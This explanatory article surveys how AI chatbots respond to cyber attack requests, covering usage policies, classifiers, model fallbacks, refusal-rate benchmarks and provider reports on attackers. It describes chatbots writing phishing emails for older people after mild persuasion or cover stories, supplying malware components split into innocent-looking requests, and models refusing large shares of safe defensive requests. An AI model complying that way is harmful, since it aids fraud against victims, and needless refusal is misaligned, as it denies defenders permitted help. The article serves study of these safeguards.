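# Cyber attack material from AI chatbots: what they produce and how providers respond

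## Attack content and the points at which a chatbot service can stop it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini write prose and program code on request, and some users want that help for cyber attacks. Attack content is text, code or guidance that someone could use to break into, damage or defraud a computer system or its users. The company that runs a chatbot and sets its rules (the provider) has to decide how much of this content the chatbot may supply. The decision is hard mainly because people who defend computers ask for nearly all the same things as attackers, often in the same words.

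Deceptive text and malicious code are two of the four recurring kinds of attack content. Deceptive text is the most familiar. In phishing, fraudsters use emails, messages and web pages that appear to come from a bank or a colleague to obtain the reader's password. Companies also send imitation phishing emails to train their own staff, and these have to be convincing to be useful. Malicious code, or malware, is software that harms the owner of the machine it runs on, for instance by stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom. Analysts take malware apart to learn how to detect it, and testers build imitations of it to check whether a company's defences react.

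The third kind is vulnerabilities and exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A software maker has to find a flaw before repairing it, and a working exploit often settles whether the flaw is serious. The last kind is help during a live intrusion, which means advice or action while someone is inside a network or trying to get in, such as choosing which machine to target next. Companies hire penetration testers to carry out such intrusions and report how they got in. Live help gives a provider more to notice than an email or exploit that the user takes away, because it is a series of answers that each depend on what the user has just found in a particular network.

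### Why the provider cannot tell who is asking

A dual-use request is one whose answer would help both attackers and defenders. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay by the AI security company Irregular, gives the example of a question about exploiting a common type of memory flaw. The question might come from a researcher doing defensive work or from a hacking group in the middle of a campaign. Many standard security tools also serve both purposes, and only the user's intent distinguishes one use from the other. Anthropic's account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, draws a similar line based on who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

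A chatbot can't confirm from a conversation alone that a user is authorised to test a system. Authorisation is the system owner's permission, usually given in a contract, and anyone can claim to have it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which loosens safeguards for security professionals whom the company has checked, requires better evidence. A small testing firm that wants to use Claude for offensive work has to show a business registration at least a year old, staff with recognised certifications, and a recent client reference or redacted test report. An ordinary chat includes none of this. Even the full set of documents establishes only that the firm does lawful testing, and doesn't show whether a particular request belongs to one of its jobs.

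### From code fragments to agents

From the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022 through 2023, would-be attackers typically asked it for the wording of an email or a fragment of code, which they then had to assemble, test and use themselves. In February 2024 OpenAI closed accounts that it linked to state-affiliated hackers. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reported that the company's models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks. Developers then built coding agents, which are chatbot models that can write and run code and use tools over many steps. Anthropic (2025) cited the rapid progress of such agents, including its own Claude Code, when it added a section on attacks against computers and networks to its usage policy that September. A month later Nimmo (2025), writing for OpenAI, still found that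 attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and got no new offensive capability from the company's models. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the top level of the company's own risk scale for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step.

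### What the usage policies forbid

All three providers ban attack content, but the length of their rules varies widely. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, cover most of the subject in one line. It bars users from damaging or breaking into systems they don't own and gives "malicious or abusive cyber activity" as an example. Separate entries forbid fraud, scams, spam, impersonation and attempts to bypass OpenAI's safeguards. The word "phishing" does not appear in these policies, but it does appear in OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent, a version that acts on websites for the user.

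The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in such documents. Without the system owner's authorisation, users may not look for vulnerabilities or exploit them, gain access, bypass security controls, or build tools that compromise many systems at once. The same section also prohibits malware, ransomware and attacks that knock a service offline. It makes an exception for security research, testing and tool development on systems the user owns, with the owner's permission, or within an official programme that invites outsiders to report flaws. The policy prohibits phishing in its section on fraud, without a similar exception. A company that wants imitation phishing emails for its staff therefore has less explicit support in the policy than one that wants its network tested, which seems odd, since both are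 routine.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified in December 2024, is the oldest of the three. It bans content that facilitates spam, phishing, malware, disruption of Google's or others' infrastructure, or circumvention of safety filters. It also has the broadest exceptions, which Google may make for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

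### One request on its way through the service

Suppose a user asks for a short program that checks a list of internet addresses and reports which ones run an outdated version of a common mail server. An administrator whose company owns those addresses needs the results before installing updates, and an intruder needs them to choose a target.

The first point is the usage policy, which gives the provider a standard to train and filter by and grounds for closing an account, but doesn't stop anyone on its own. Anthropic's rules allow the mail-server program if the user owns the servers or has permission to check them, and arguably forbid it otherwise. The provider can't tell from the request which is the case.

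Next is the model's own training. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure: developers write a detailed policy, derive examples from it with the help of people and of other models, and train the model on them to refuse or flag malicious requests. The paper's complaint is that rules about the user's intent fail in both directions, since they turn away defenders and let through attackers who hide their purpose. It proposes that developers weigh the content of the request by five properties:

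- how much the answer would contribute to an offensive action
- how much harm that action could do
- how much the answer would help defence
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing
- how technically complex it is

The mail-server program would probably do well on that test, because administrators often need such checks and the code is not hard to write. Irregular also considers complexity, arguing that anything taught in an undergraduate degree is easy to find without a chatbot.

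At this point the model has access only to the conversation and any files in it. It has no record of who owns the addresses, and a user can split a large harmful job into small requests that each look innocent. Its behaviour also varies with factors unrelated to the user's rights. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that identical security questions drew more or less help depending on what came earlier in the conversation. Training has improved, at least by OpenAI's own measure. In a set of attempts to talk the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve on that test, so other safeguards are needed as well.

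A classifier is a separate automated system that checks requests or replies and can trigger a block. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models, and they cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that text the user never typed can therefore trigger one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes another type, which works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and can stop a reply partway through. Because a classifier takes no part in the conversation, a user who talks the model into helping still has to get past the classifier.

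The classifier works from much the same evidence, however, and that evidence still does not show whether the user has permission. The provider therefore has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and letting more dangerous ones through. Anthropic keeps a "safety margin" of harmless or low-risk requests that it blocks on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It counts scanning publicly accessible systems as low-risk and expects to allow many such requests, but it blocks a large fraction of the low-risk group, so the administrator with the mail servers may well be stopped. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models, and conceded that they can create friction for benign users. Classifiers can also block requests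 that the policy allows. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block outright.

A provider can respond to a flagged request by passing it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. When someone asks the Fable models for offensive techniques, the request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label with the name of the model that replied. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same arrangement for Opus 5 and 5.5 when someone asks for exploits or penetration testing, though a request to search source code for flaws can stay with the newer model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar fallback in early 2026, when suspicious traffic to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex went to GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced the automatic switch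 with an extra safety check, during which the user could choose to retry with a smaller model.

Fallback to an older model withholds the stronger model's extra skill but leaves the topic open. This makes almost no difference to someone who wants the mail-server program, because an older model can write it too, but someone who wants a new exploit for a well-defended system loses much more. The approach works only as far as the provider has correctly judged what the older model can do. The older model also has its own safeguards.

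Account review covers a user's requests over time, which the earlier layers mostly do not. A single request for a list of outdated mail servers means little, but it looks more suspicious if the same user then asks how to get into those servers and what to do once inside. OpenAI runs automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations. A user who sends many risky requests can face extra checks for a while on everything sent from the account, including questions unrelated to security. With Astra, the account's record can also affect the model's answers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that it can refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. Account review misses work that someone spreads over several accounts or providers, and anything the user does with an answer outside the chatbot.

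Suspension is the last step. Anthropic may warn a user, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the procedure for software developers who build on its models. Once suspicious traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model. If the developer has given each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. Google's help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mixture of automated detection and human review, followed by notices and, for repeated violations, restrictions that can extend to the person's entire Google account. Google and OpenAI both offer appeals. OpenAI and Anthropic state that a blocked request does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules, which is a sensible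 caution because the filters are so wide. A ban comes after the chatbot has delivered its earlier answers, and it does not prevent anyone from opening another account, though Anthropic forbids that.

### Four outcomes and one ambiguous number

The user sees one of four results, which Yang and colleagues define. The mail-server request can illustrate each.

- Refusal: the model itself declines and gives no meaningful help.
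- Bounded assistance: the reply is useful but holds back the operational part. The model might explain how administrators keep track of software versions, without writing the program.
- Compliance: the model supplies what the user asked for and withholds nothing material, in this case the finished program.
- Provider block: the provider's system stops the exchange, and the user gets no answer from the model.

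Published "refusal rates" do not always separate refusals by the model from blocks by the provider. In an invented test of 100 requests, 20 end in refusals, 30 in provider blocks, 25 in bounded answers and 25 in full ones. Three different rates can be correctly calculated from these results. Someone studying how the model behaves would report 20%. Someone studying whether users got an answer would add the blocks and report 50%. A third person might exclude the blocked requests and divide 20 by the remaining 70, which gives about 29%.

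It is easy to confuse a classifier block with a refusal by the model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains to developers that the two are different events, but that Anthropic's programming interface returns both under the label "refusal". A second field gives the type of classifier, but it can be empty. A tester who counts only the labels therefore gets 50% without separating blocks from refusals.

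Researchers also choose deliberately how to count provider blocks, and their methods differ. Yang and colleagues report these blocks separately, so readers can tell which layer acted. *CyberDualEval* (2026), another test of dual-use requests, records a refusal whenever the provider's system intervenes, even if it falls back to a weaker model. This is a reasonable way to measure what the stronger model reveals, but it can misdescribe what the user received. If a weaker model had answered all 30 blocked requests in the invented test, the refusal rate under this method would still be 50%, even though 80 of the 100 requests would have received some kind of answer.

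Even a carefully defined refusal rate doesn't measure what a chatbot produces when it doesn't refuse. Two chatbots could each refuse 50 of 100 requests, with one answering the rest with complete programs and the other with cautious explanations. Even a complete program may not run. Yang and colleagues used "compliance" to mean that the model delivered a capability, but they did not test the procedures on live systems.

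## What chatbots answered when researchers tested them

Yang and colleagues counted their four outcomes on 3R-Bench, a set of 150 real questions from Security StackExchange, a public website for computer security questions. They started with 66,443 downloaded records and removed duplicates, fragments and anything that wasn't a question written by a person, which left 13,765. They picked 300 of these for three security experts to review and kept only questions that all three accepted.

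The set has three groups of 50 questions. Benign questions have a clear defensive, educational or administrative purpose. Ambiguous ones ask for something an attacker could also use, or leave out whether the person has permission to test the system. High-risk ones seek help that could lead directly to a break-in, stolen passwords or working malware. The label depends on what the answer could do, regardless of who is asking. A question that mentioned testing the person's own server could still be labelled high-risk, because the researchers didn't treat that claim as proof.

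The eight models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), and MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next from Chinese companies. Each model received every question in a separate, empty conversation, without tools. To compare the risk groups, Yang and colleagues give figures for 25 questions from each, or 200 answers per group. The models answered fully in 199 of the 200 benign cases, 144 of the ambiguous ones (72%) and 102 of the high-risk ones (51%).

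On all 50 ambiguous questions the compliance rate was 75.3%, or 301 of 400 answers. The models got there in very different ways:

| Model | Refusal | Bounded assistance | Compliance | Provider block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 3 | 47 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 3 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 21 | 25 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 16 | 33 | 0 |
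| MiniMax M2.5 | 8 | 9 | 33 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 12 | 38 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0 | 2 | 48 | 0 |

Only nine of the 400 answers were refusals, and eight of those came from MiniMax. But about a quarter of the answers fell short of full help, mostly because the models gave bounded assistance, so counting refusals alone understates how often these models limit their help. Sol never refused an ambiguous question itself, but OpenAI's system blocked ten of its 50 answers. Luna, from the same family, had no answers blocked and gave bounded answers to 16 questions.

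The two Claude models were among those that gave full answers most often. Opus 4.6 fully answered 72 of the 75 questions on the mixed panel, so it answered at least 22 of the 25 high-risk ones in full. Sol fully answered 44, and OpenAI blocked another 19. These results don't show how the companies compare today, because Anthropic's fallback is a feature of its newer models. The compliance rate on the ambiguous questions also varied from 57.8% to 81.0%, depending on the earlier conversation.

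The 51% for high-risk questions may overstate the danger, because these questions came from a public website where anyone could reply, and a chatbot's full answer may have added little to what the person could already read there. It also isn't an estimate for everyday use, because the researchers chose equal numbers of questions from each group, and high-risk questions are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic.

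*CyberDualEval* found evidence to the contrary. Its researchers built 430 tasks from programs with known flaws and, for each task, asked ten models to analyze a flaw, demonstrate that it was real, and write a working exploit. Seven of the models were closed, which means that people can use them only through a provider's service. Five of these refused every request that the researchers classed as risky, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The other two closed models helped with some risky requests and were poor at telling more dangerous demonstrations from less dangerous ones. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, rarely refused anything.

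These results conflict with 3R-Bench less than they seem to. A request to turn a particular flaw into an exploit is much more explicit than most forum questions. *CyberDualEval* also used newer models, and it counted blocks by the provider as refusals. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

The same model can refuse often in one test and rarely in another, so a refusal rate means little without its test setting. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as coding agents looking for exploitable flaws in websites. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time. In a more realistic setting, neither refused at all, and six of the eight models refused at most 5% of requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused most often there, at 62%, down from 100%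 in the other setting.

### Requests for malicious code

The best-known early figure for how often chatbots refuse to write malicious code comes from *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put 473 requests for malicious code to eleven models, which refused 28.71% of them on average. The figure is now dated. Nine of the models were small open-weight models that the researchers could run on their own hardware, and the other two were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 refused 35.73% of the requests, the sixth-highest rate, behind five of the small models.

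The average also combines two kinds of task. When the request described a program in words, the models refused 40.36% of the time. When the researchers supplied malicious code and asked the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language, refusals fell to 11.52%. GPT-4's refusal rate fell from 53.9% to 8.9%. The researchers suspected that models are less sensitive to harmful intent when the input is code. The average also includes 100 requests designed to get round the models' training. On average, the models refused 60.8% of the 80 requests that openly stated their malicious purpose.

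Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed RMCBench and twelve other test sets released between 2023 and 2025 and concluded that their refusal rates are not meaningfully comparable. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 requests and sort malware into categories that don't match. More importantly, researchers used them to measure different things.

In MalwareBench, models refused about 61% of 320 plainly worded requests, but only about 40% after the researchers disguised them. CIRCLE tests chatbots that run code as well as write it, using requests that try to use up the machine's memory, processor or disk space. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of these and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%. Scam2Prompt sent models harmless, ordinary programming requests and counted how often the resulting code contained the address of a scam website, which happened in 12.7% to 43.8%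 of cases depending on the model. A model that produces such code has made a serious mistake, but it hasn't agreed to help a criminal. Because the three tests measure different things, their results can't be meaningfully combined into one ranking.

A less obvious difference is whether the request is for a program or an explanation. Someone who learns how password-stealing software works still has to write it, while someone who receives the program may only have to run it. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished test of thirteen coding models, which are models specialised for programming. The models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but were less strict with matching requests for code. The gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the test is unpublished, outsiders can't yet check which models had the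 smallest and largest gaps. If the figures hold up, some coding models often write harmful programs that they would refuse to explain.

For example, suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for explanations and 35% of requests for code. RMCBench consists almost entirely of requests for code, so the model's overall refusal rate there would be about 35%. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests from 2023, has only 129 requests for code. The same model would refuse about 80% of AdvBench's requests and look more than twice as safe.

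Young and Moody propose sorting the requests before testing models on them. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), they pooled 3,133 requests from four test sets and had five AI models label each one as a request for code or for knowledge, with three votes needed to decide the label. All five models agreed on 69.3% of the requests. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), they repeated the exercise with 6,675 requests from eight test sets. The judges labelled 4,748 requests as code and 1,923 as knowledge, and were unanimous on 76.9%.

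The two panels gave the same label to 94.45% of the requests that both judged. Young and Moody take this as evidence that the distinction is real and doesn't depend on who is judging. They describe the second panel as sharing no judge with the first, but the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next appears in both lists, so the check is slightly less independent than they suggest. Safeguards at the service hosting one of the judges blocked 123 requests, even though the model only had to classify them. Neither prompt bank measures how chatbots respond, but a researcher who uses one knows what kind of request the refusal rate covers.

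### Phishing emails aimed at older people

In September 2025, Reuters (2025) reported on a test of deceptive text that involved both chatbots and people. Its journalists asked six chatbots for phishing emails designed to fool older Americans: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Grok wrote such an email on request. The other five mostly refused when the request made the fraud obvious, but all of them complied after mild persuasion or a simple cover story.

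The answers were also inconsistent. Grok refused one request, then granted it a few minutes later in a new conversation. Gemini turned down one journalist and helped another who asked for much the same thing on the same day. This inconsistency helps fraudsters nearly as much as compliance would, because a fraudster who is refused loses only the time it takes to ask again. Four of the chatbots (Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and DeepSeek) also gave detailed advice on running a whole fraud campaign.

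To find out whether the emails would fool anyone, Reuters worked with Fred Heiding, a Harvard phishing researcher. The journalists picked the nine most convincing emails from several dozen. These came from five of the chatbots. Gemini was not tested because there were too few volunteers to include a sixth chatbot. Heiding sent the emails to 108 older people in California who had volunteered for a study about emails, and about 11% of them clicked on a link.

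*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) gives the counts behind that percentage. Each volunteer received one to three emails, 268 in total, and twelve people clicked. Reuters also quotes the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent test phishing emails to their own staff and found that 5.8% of the emails succeeded. The 11% is a share of people, so it cannot be compared directly with Proofpoint's share of emails. Twelve clicks from 268 emails is 4.5%, slightly below Proofpoint's figure, although office workers and older volunteers are not really comparable groups.

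Eight of the twelve clicks were on emails written by Meta AI, three on emails by Grok and one on an email by Claude. Nobody clicked on the emails by ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Twelve clicks are too few to show which chatbot writes the most deceptive emails, and Heiding had not designed the study to find that out.

Heiding and Lermen describe the twelve as "compromised", which is too strong. The link led straight to a page explaining the study, so we can't know how many would have gone on to enter a password or card number. Choosing the most convincing emails probably raised the click rate, but the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and got several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual.

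The Reuters test had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the fraud more effective. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), a journal article, makes that comparison. The researchers sent emails to 101 participants, using a tool that collected public information about each person to personalise the message. Ordinary scam emails drew clicks from 12%. Emails by human experts and emails written entirely by AI both reached 54%, and AI emails with some human help reached 56%, a difference too small to matter with 101 participants. Personalisation is probably one reason these rates are so much higher than in the Reuters test. If the result holds more widely, an attacker who could already hire a skilled writer gets no more clicks by using AI. However, AI lets one person produce many tailored emails quickly and cheaply.

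Google was the only company to tell Reuters about a specific change to a product. It said it had retrained Gemini and added safeguards after learning of the test results, but it would not give details, and outsiders had no way to judge how well the changes worked. Anthropic pointed to its ban on phishing and said it may suspend or close the accounts of people who break it. Meta called the problem an industry-wide challenge and said it invests in safeguards and testing. OpenAI declined to comment on the test results but said it relies on several layers of protection and works to disrupt scams. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond.

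Reuters also spoke to three people whom criminals had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. They had routinely used ChatGPT there to translate, role-play and write believable replies to victims' questions. Much of that work looks like ordinary writing help, so a chatbot that refused every request for a phishing email could still be useful to such an operation. A test of only phishing requests would miss this.

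The problem seems to persist in later models, at least when they act for the user. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) describes a test of models that operate a phone. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 1.4% of online fraud tasks at the first step, and Seed 2.0 Pro, another commercial model, refused 2.8%. Both refused harassment tasks more often, at 7.2% and 11.5%. The researchers think that most commercial models, except GPT-5.4, react to openly hostile tasks but miss harmful ones that look like an everyday action. Fraud usually looks like an everyday action. All these rates are for the first step, and a model can still stop later in the task.

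### Whether the answers work

JAWS-Bench, one of the test sets in Young and Moody's review, also ran the code the models wrote. It gave coding agents 182 requests from RMCBench. The agents accepted 61% of them, but only 27% led to a program that ran from start to finish. Counting every accepted request as a working program would have more than doubled the total. When the agents had to finish a large, partly written malicious project instead, 32% of the results were ready to use.

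Newer models do better. *CyberDualEval* checked some answers automatically, for instance by running an exploit against both the flawed version of a program and the repaired one. On these tasks, the three open-weight models succeeded with 59% to 64% of the risky requests, almost as often as with the safe ones. The programs ran on an isolated network with no internet connection. An intruder would also have to find a victim who runs the flawed version and avoid being noticed, neither of which the test covers.

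The same researchers also measured how much a partial answer helps an attacker. They asked two models to write a full exploit, with and without a working demonstration of the flaw. In 27 tasks the demonstration was already close to a usable attack. Each model succeeded on 26 of these with the demonstration, while one succeeded on 15 and the other on 21 without it. Withholding such a demonstration therefore hinders an attacker, but not by much if the attacker's model can write most of the exploits without it. On nine tasks where the demonstration proved only that the flaw could be reached, neither model produced an exploit.

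### How far the judges agree

Researchers have to decide which requests are risky before they can calculate a refusal rate. *CyberDualEval* used three security experts, with more than five years of practical experience on average, to score each demonstration from one to four according to how close it would bring an attacker to a usable attack. Any two experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time. They agreed more often, in 82.4% of cases, on whether a request was safe or risky, and therefore on whether the chatbot should help.

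Yang and colleagues excluded from 3R-Bench every question their experts could not agree on. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the set easier than real traffic, because providers have to respond to disputed questions too.

Researchers rely heavily on AI judges to classify the replies because there are thousands to read. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the answers in 3R-Bench, including its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked a sample of 64 answers and agreed on 60. Three experts then reviewed 200 answers, with an emphasis on doubtful ones, and after discussion confirmed every label. That is a fairly strong check for this field, where none of the thirteen test sets in Young and Moody's review reports how well independent raters agreed on its refusal labels.

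RMCBench used GPT-4 to label the chatbots' replies. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of 269 replies themselves and agreed with GPT-4's labels on 237, or 88%. (The paper's figure of 96.2% is weighted.) In 27 of the 32 mismatches, GPT-4 labelled as harmful a reply that the researchers considered meaningless, such as a scrap of code that did nothing. This kind of error inflates the number of harmful answers but barely affects the refusal rate.

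### How quickly the results go out of date

These results vary slightly by chance. When Yang and colleagues asked all eight models the same ten ambiguous questions three times, they got 63, 67 and 66 full answers out of 80. Changes to the models affect the results far more. GPT-4, the strongest model in RMCBench, dates from 2023, and the Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3R-Bench already have successors with different safeguards.

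A provider can also change its filters without renaming the model. Yang and colleagues used the models through the providers' own services and had only a limited view of the safeguards, so repeating the test with the same model names a few months later could give different rates. Google says it retrained Gemini as soon as it heard from Reuters, so the findings about that chatbot may have been out of date when they appeared.

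## What attackers got from ChatGPT and Gemini

Only the provider sees what real attackers ask a chatbot for, but some of this becomes public when a provider closes accounts and publishes a case report. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users were developing malware to steal passwords and control other people's computers remotely. OpenAI concluded that a Russian-speaking operator was managing several accounts. It linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it saw the users posting evidence of their work in a Telegram channel dedicated to those groups.

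OpenAI suspected these groups because of the Telegram posts, but it doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the accounts. Its filters may have flagged them, or an investigator may have started from the channel. In its full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI says it generally looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. These users kept returning to the same code in different conversations, which suggested a continuing project rather than occasional testing.

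ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious content, including exploits and keyloggers (programs that record what a person types). But it supplied working code, with advice on deploying it, to run programs unnoticed, get past Windows security warnings, extract passwords saved in browsers, read cryptocurrency wallets and control a machine remotely. Many of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows and several rounds of debugging. Others were for routine tasks, such as generating passwords in bulk and automating job applications.

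OpenAI closed all the accounts it linked to the activity and shared identifying details with industry partners, but the users already had their code by then.

### Harmless parts of a harmful program

A remote-support tool lets a technician see and control a distant computer. A password manager may read the passwords stored in a browser to import them, and backup software copies files to another machine. These are all legitimate tools, but a program that combines their functions and is hidden from the computer's owner is spyware.

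This is why OpenAI can truthfully report that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" even though the same users made progress. Suppose a criminal sends twelve requests, two openly malicious and ten for ordinary-looking parts of a program. If the model refuses the two and answers the ten, it has refused every openly malicious request, but the criminal still has most of the program. Yang and colleagues would count all ten answers as compliance.

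Refusing all the parts would turn away many honest users. OpenAI places such requests in a "gray zone" and gives translating texts, modifying code and creating a website as examples. The alternative is to review many requests together, but that works only if the provider knows which ones are related.

The October 2025 report describes a second case, in which OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts whose users wrote in Korean and whose activity overlapped with a phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions. The evidence was consistent with North Korean hackers, though OpenAI could not confirm this. Each account seemed to stick to one task, such as converting a browser extension or setting up a private network connection, so someone who reviewed only one of them would have seen what looked like routine software development. But OpenAI noticed that many of the accounts were active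 during the same short periods. Some requests were also much more suspicious, including those for phishing emails and scripts to extract saved passwords.

Some of ChatGPT's answers to the Russian-speaking users also look more like the dual-use security help that providers argue over than like ordinary programming. OpenAI describes the cyber activity in its report as generally "otherwise innocuous requests", which seems too mild for code that gets past Windows security warnings. A penetration tester might have a good reason to ask for such code, but most programmers never would.

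### How much the users gained

OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT gave the Russian-speaking users capabilities they could not have obtained from public sources. It reached much the same conclusion about the Korean-language accounts and a third cluster, whose users wrote in Chinese. Those users targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party.

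OpenAI is probably right on this narrow point, because access to a chatbot had not turned these users into experts. The Russian-speaking users already knew a good deal about Windows. The Chinese-language group discussed encryption at length with ChatGPT but still set it up weakly, and the group left implausible contact details in the signatures of its phishing emails.

But public availability is a weak test of uplift, because a programmer with enough time and the right manuals could have written nearly any code that a chatbot produced in 2025. Uplift also includes speed and scale, and OpenAI's account contains signs of both. The Chinese-language group used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and to adjust their tone and wording for each region. OpenAI concluded that the group valued speed and localisation over new offensive capability. Help with localisation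 could make a campaign in Japan worth attempting for a team without a good Japanese writer. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time these groups saved or how many more people they could target.

"No evidence" also partly reflects what OpenAI could observe. The company acknowledges that it could not verify what the users did outside ChatGPT, where they would have assembled and used the malware. The judgement is also about 2025 models, and OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra far higher.

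### OpenAI's cases from 2026

The cyber material in OpenAI's reports from 2026 is mostly deceptive text. The February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes one case close to espionage. Users of a small set of accounts, probably run from China, asked ChatGPT for information about people in the United States, the locations of federal buildings, and advice on face-swapping software. They also had it draft emails to state officials and policy analysts in the name of a consulting company. OpenAI thought the emails resembled social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access.

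The same report describes two scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia. One ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men, and OpenAI estimated that it likely defrauded hundreds of people a month. The other posed as law firms and offered to recover money for fraud victims. Members of this second network used ChatGPT most often to translate messages, as the scam workers who spoke to Reuters had done. OpenAI could not confirm the estimates of harm, which rest mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT.

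In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported on another Cambodian operation. OpenAI banned its accounts and also blocked new registrations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October) are about covert propaganda.

In one propaganda case from the February report, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help in planning it.

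### Attackers who used Gemini

Google's reports come from Google Threat Intelligence Group, its team that tracks hackers, and give more space to state-backed groups. *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, an iTnews article on the team's November 2025 report, noted that groups from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had all misused Gemini that year despite Google's safeguards. Some had given Gemini a harmless pretext for their requests.

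Google Threat Intelligence Group's May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes several ways attackers used AI. The group UNC2814 used Gemini to look for vulnerabilities in routers and similar devices. The Chinese group APT27 used it to speed up work on an application for managing what was probably a network of relay devices, which hackers use to hide where an intrusion comes from. The North Korean group APT45 sent an AI model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI, a much stronger claim about scale than any in OpenAI's malware cases. Google does not name the model APT45 used, so this may not be a case of Gemini misuse.

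In another case, attackers built Gemini into the malware itself. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, used Gemini as it ran to choose what to tap on the victim's screen. The Russian-speaking attackers who used ChatGPT, by contrast, took the code it wrote and ran it without the model. A provider can interrupt malware that depends on its model by cutting off access, and Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY. However, the malware's makers had prepared for this and could send it new access details remotely.

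The May report is best known for describing a zero-day exploit, meaning one for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, that criminals planned to use. Google concluded with high confidence that they had developed it with AI, based on the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. Google does not believe that they used Gemini. The exploit bypassed a second login check in a popular administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. Google worked with the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

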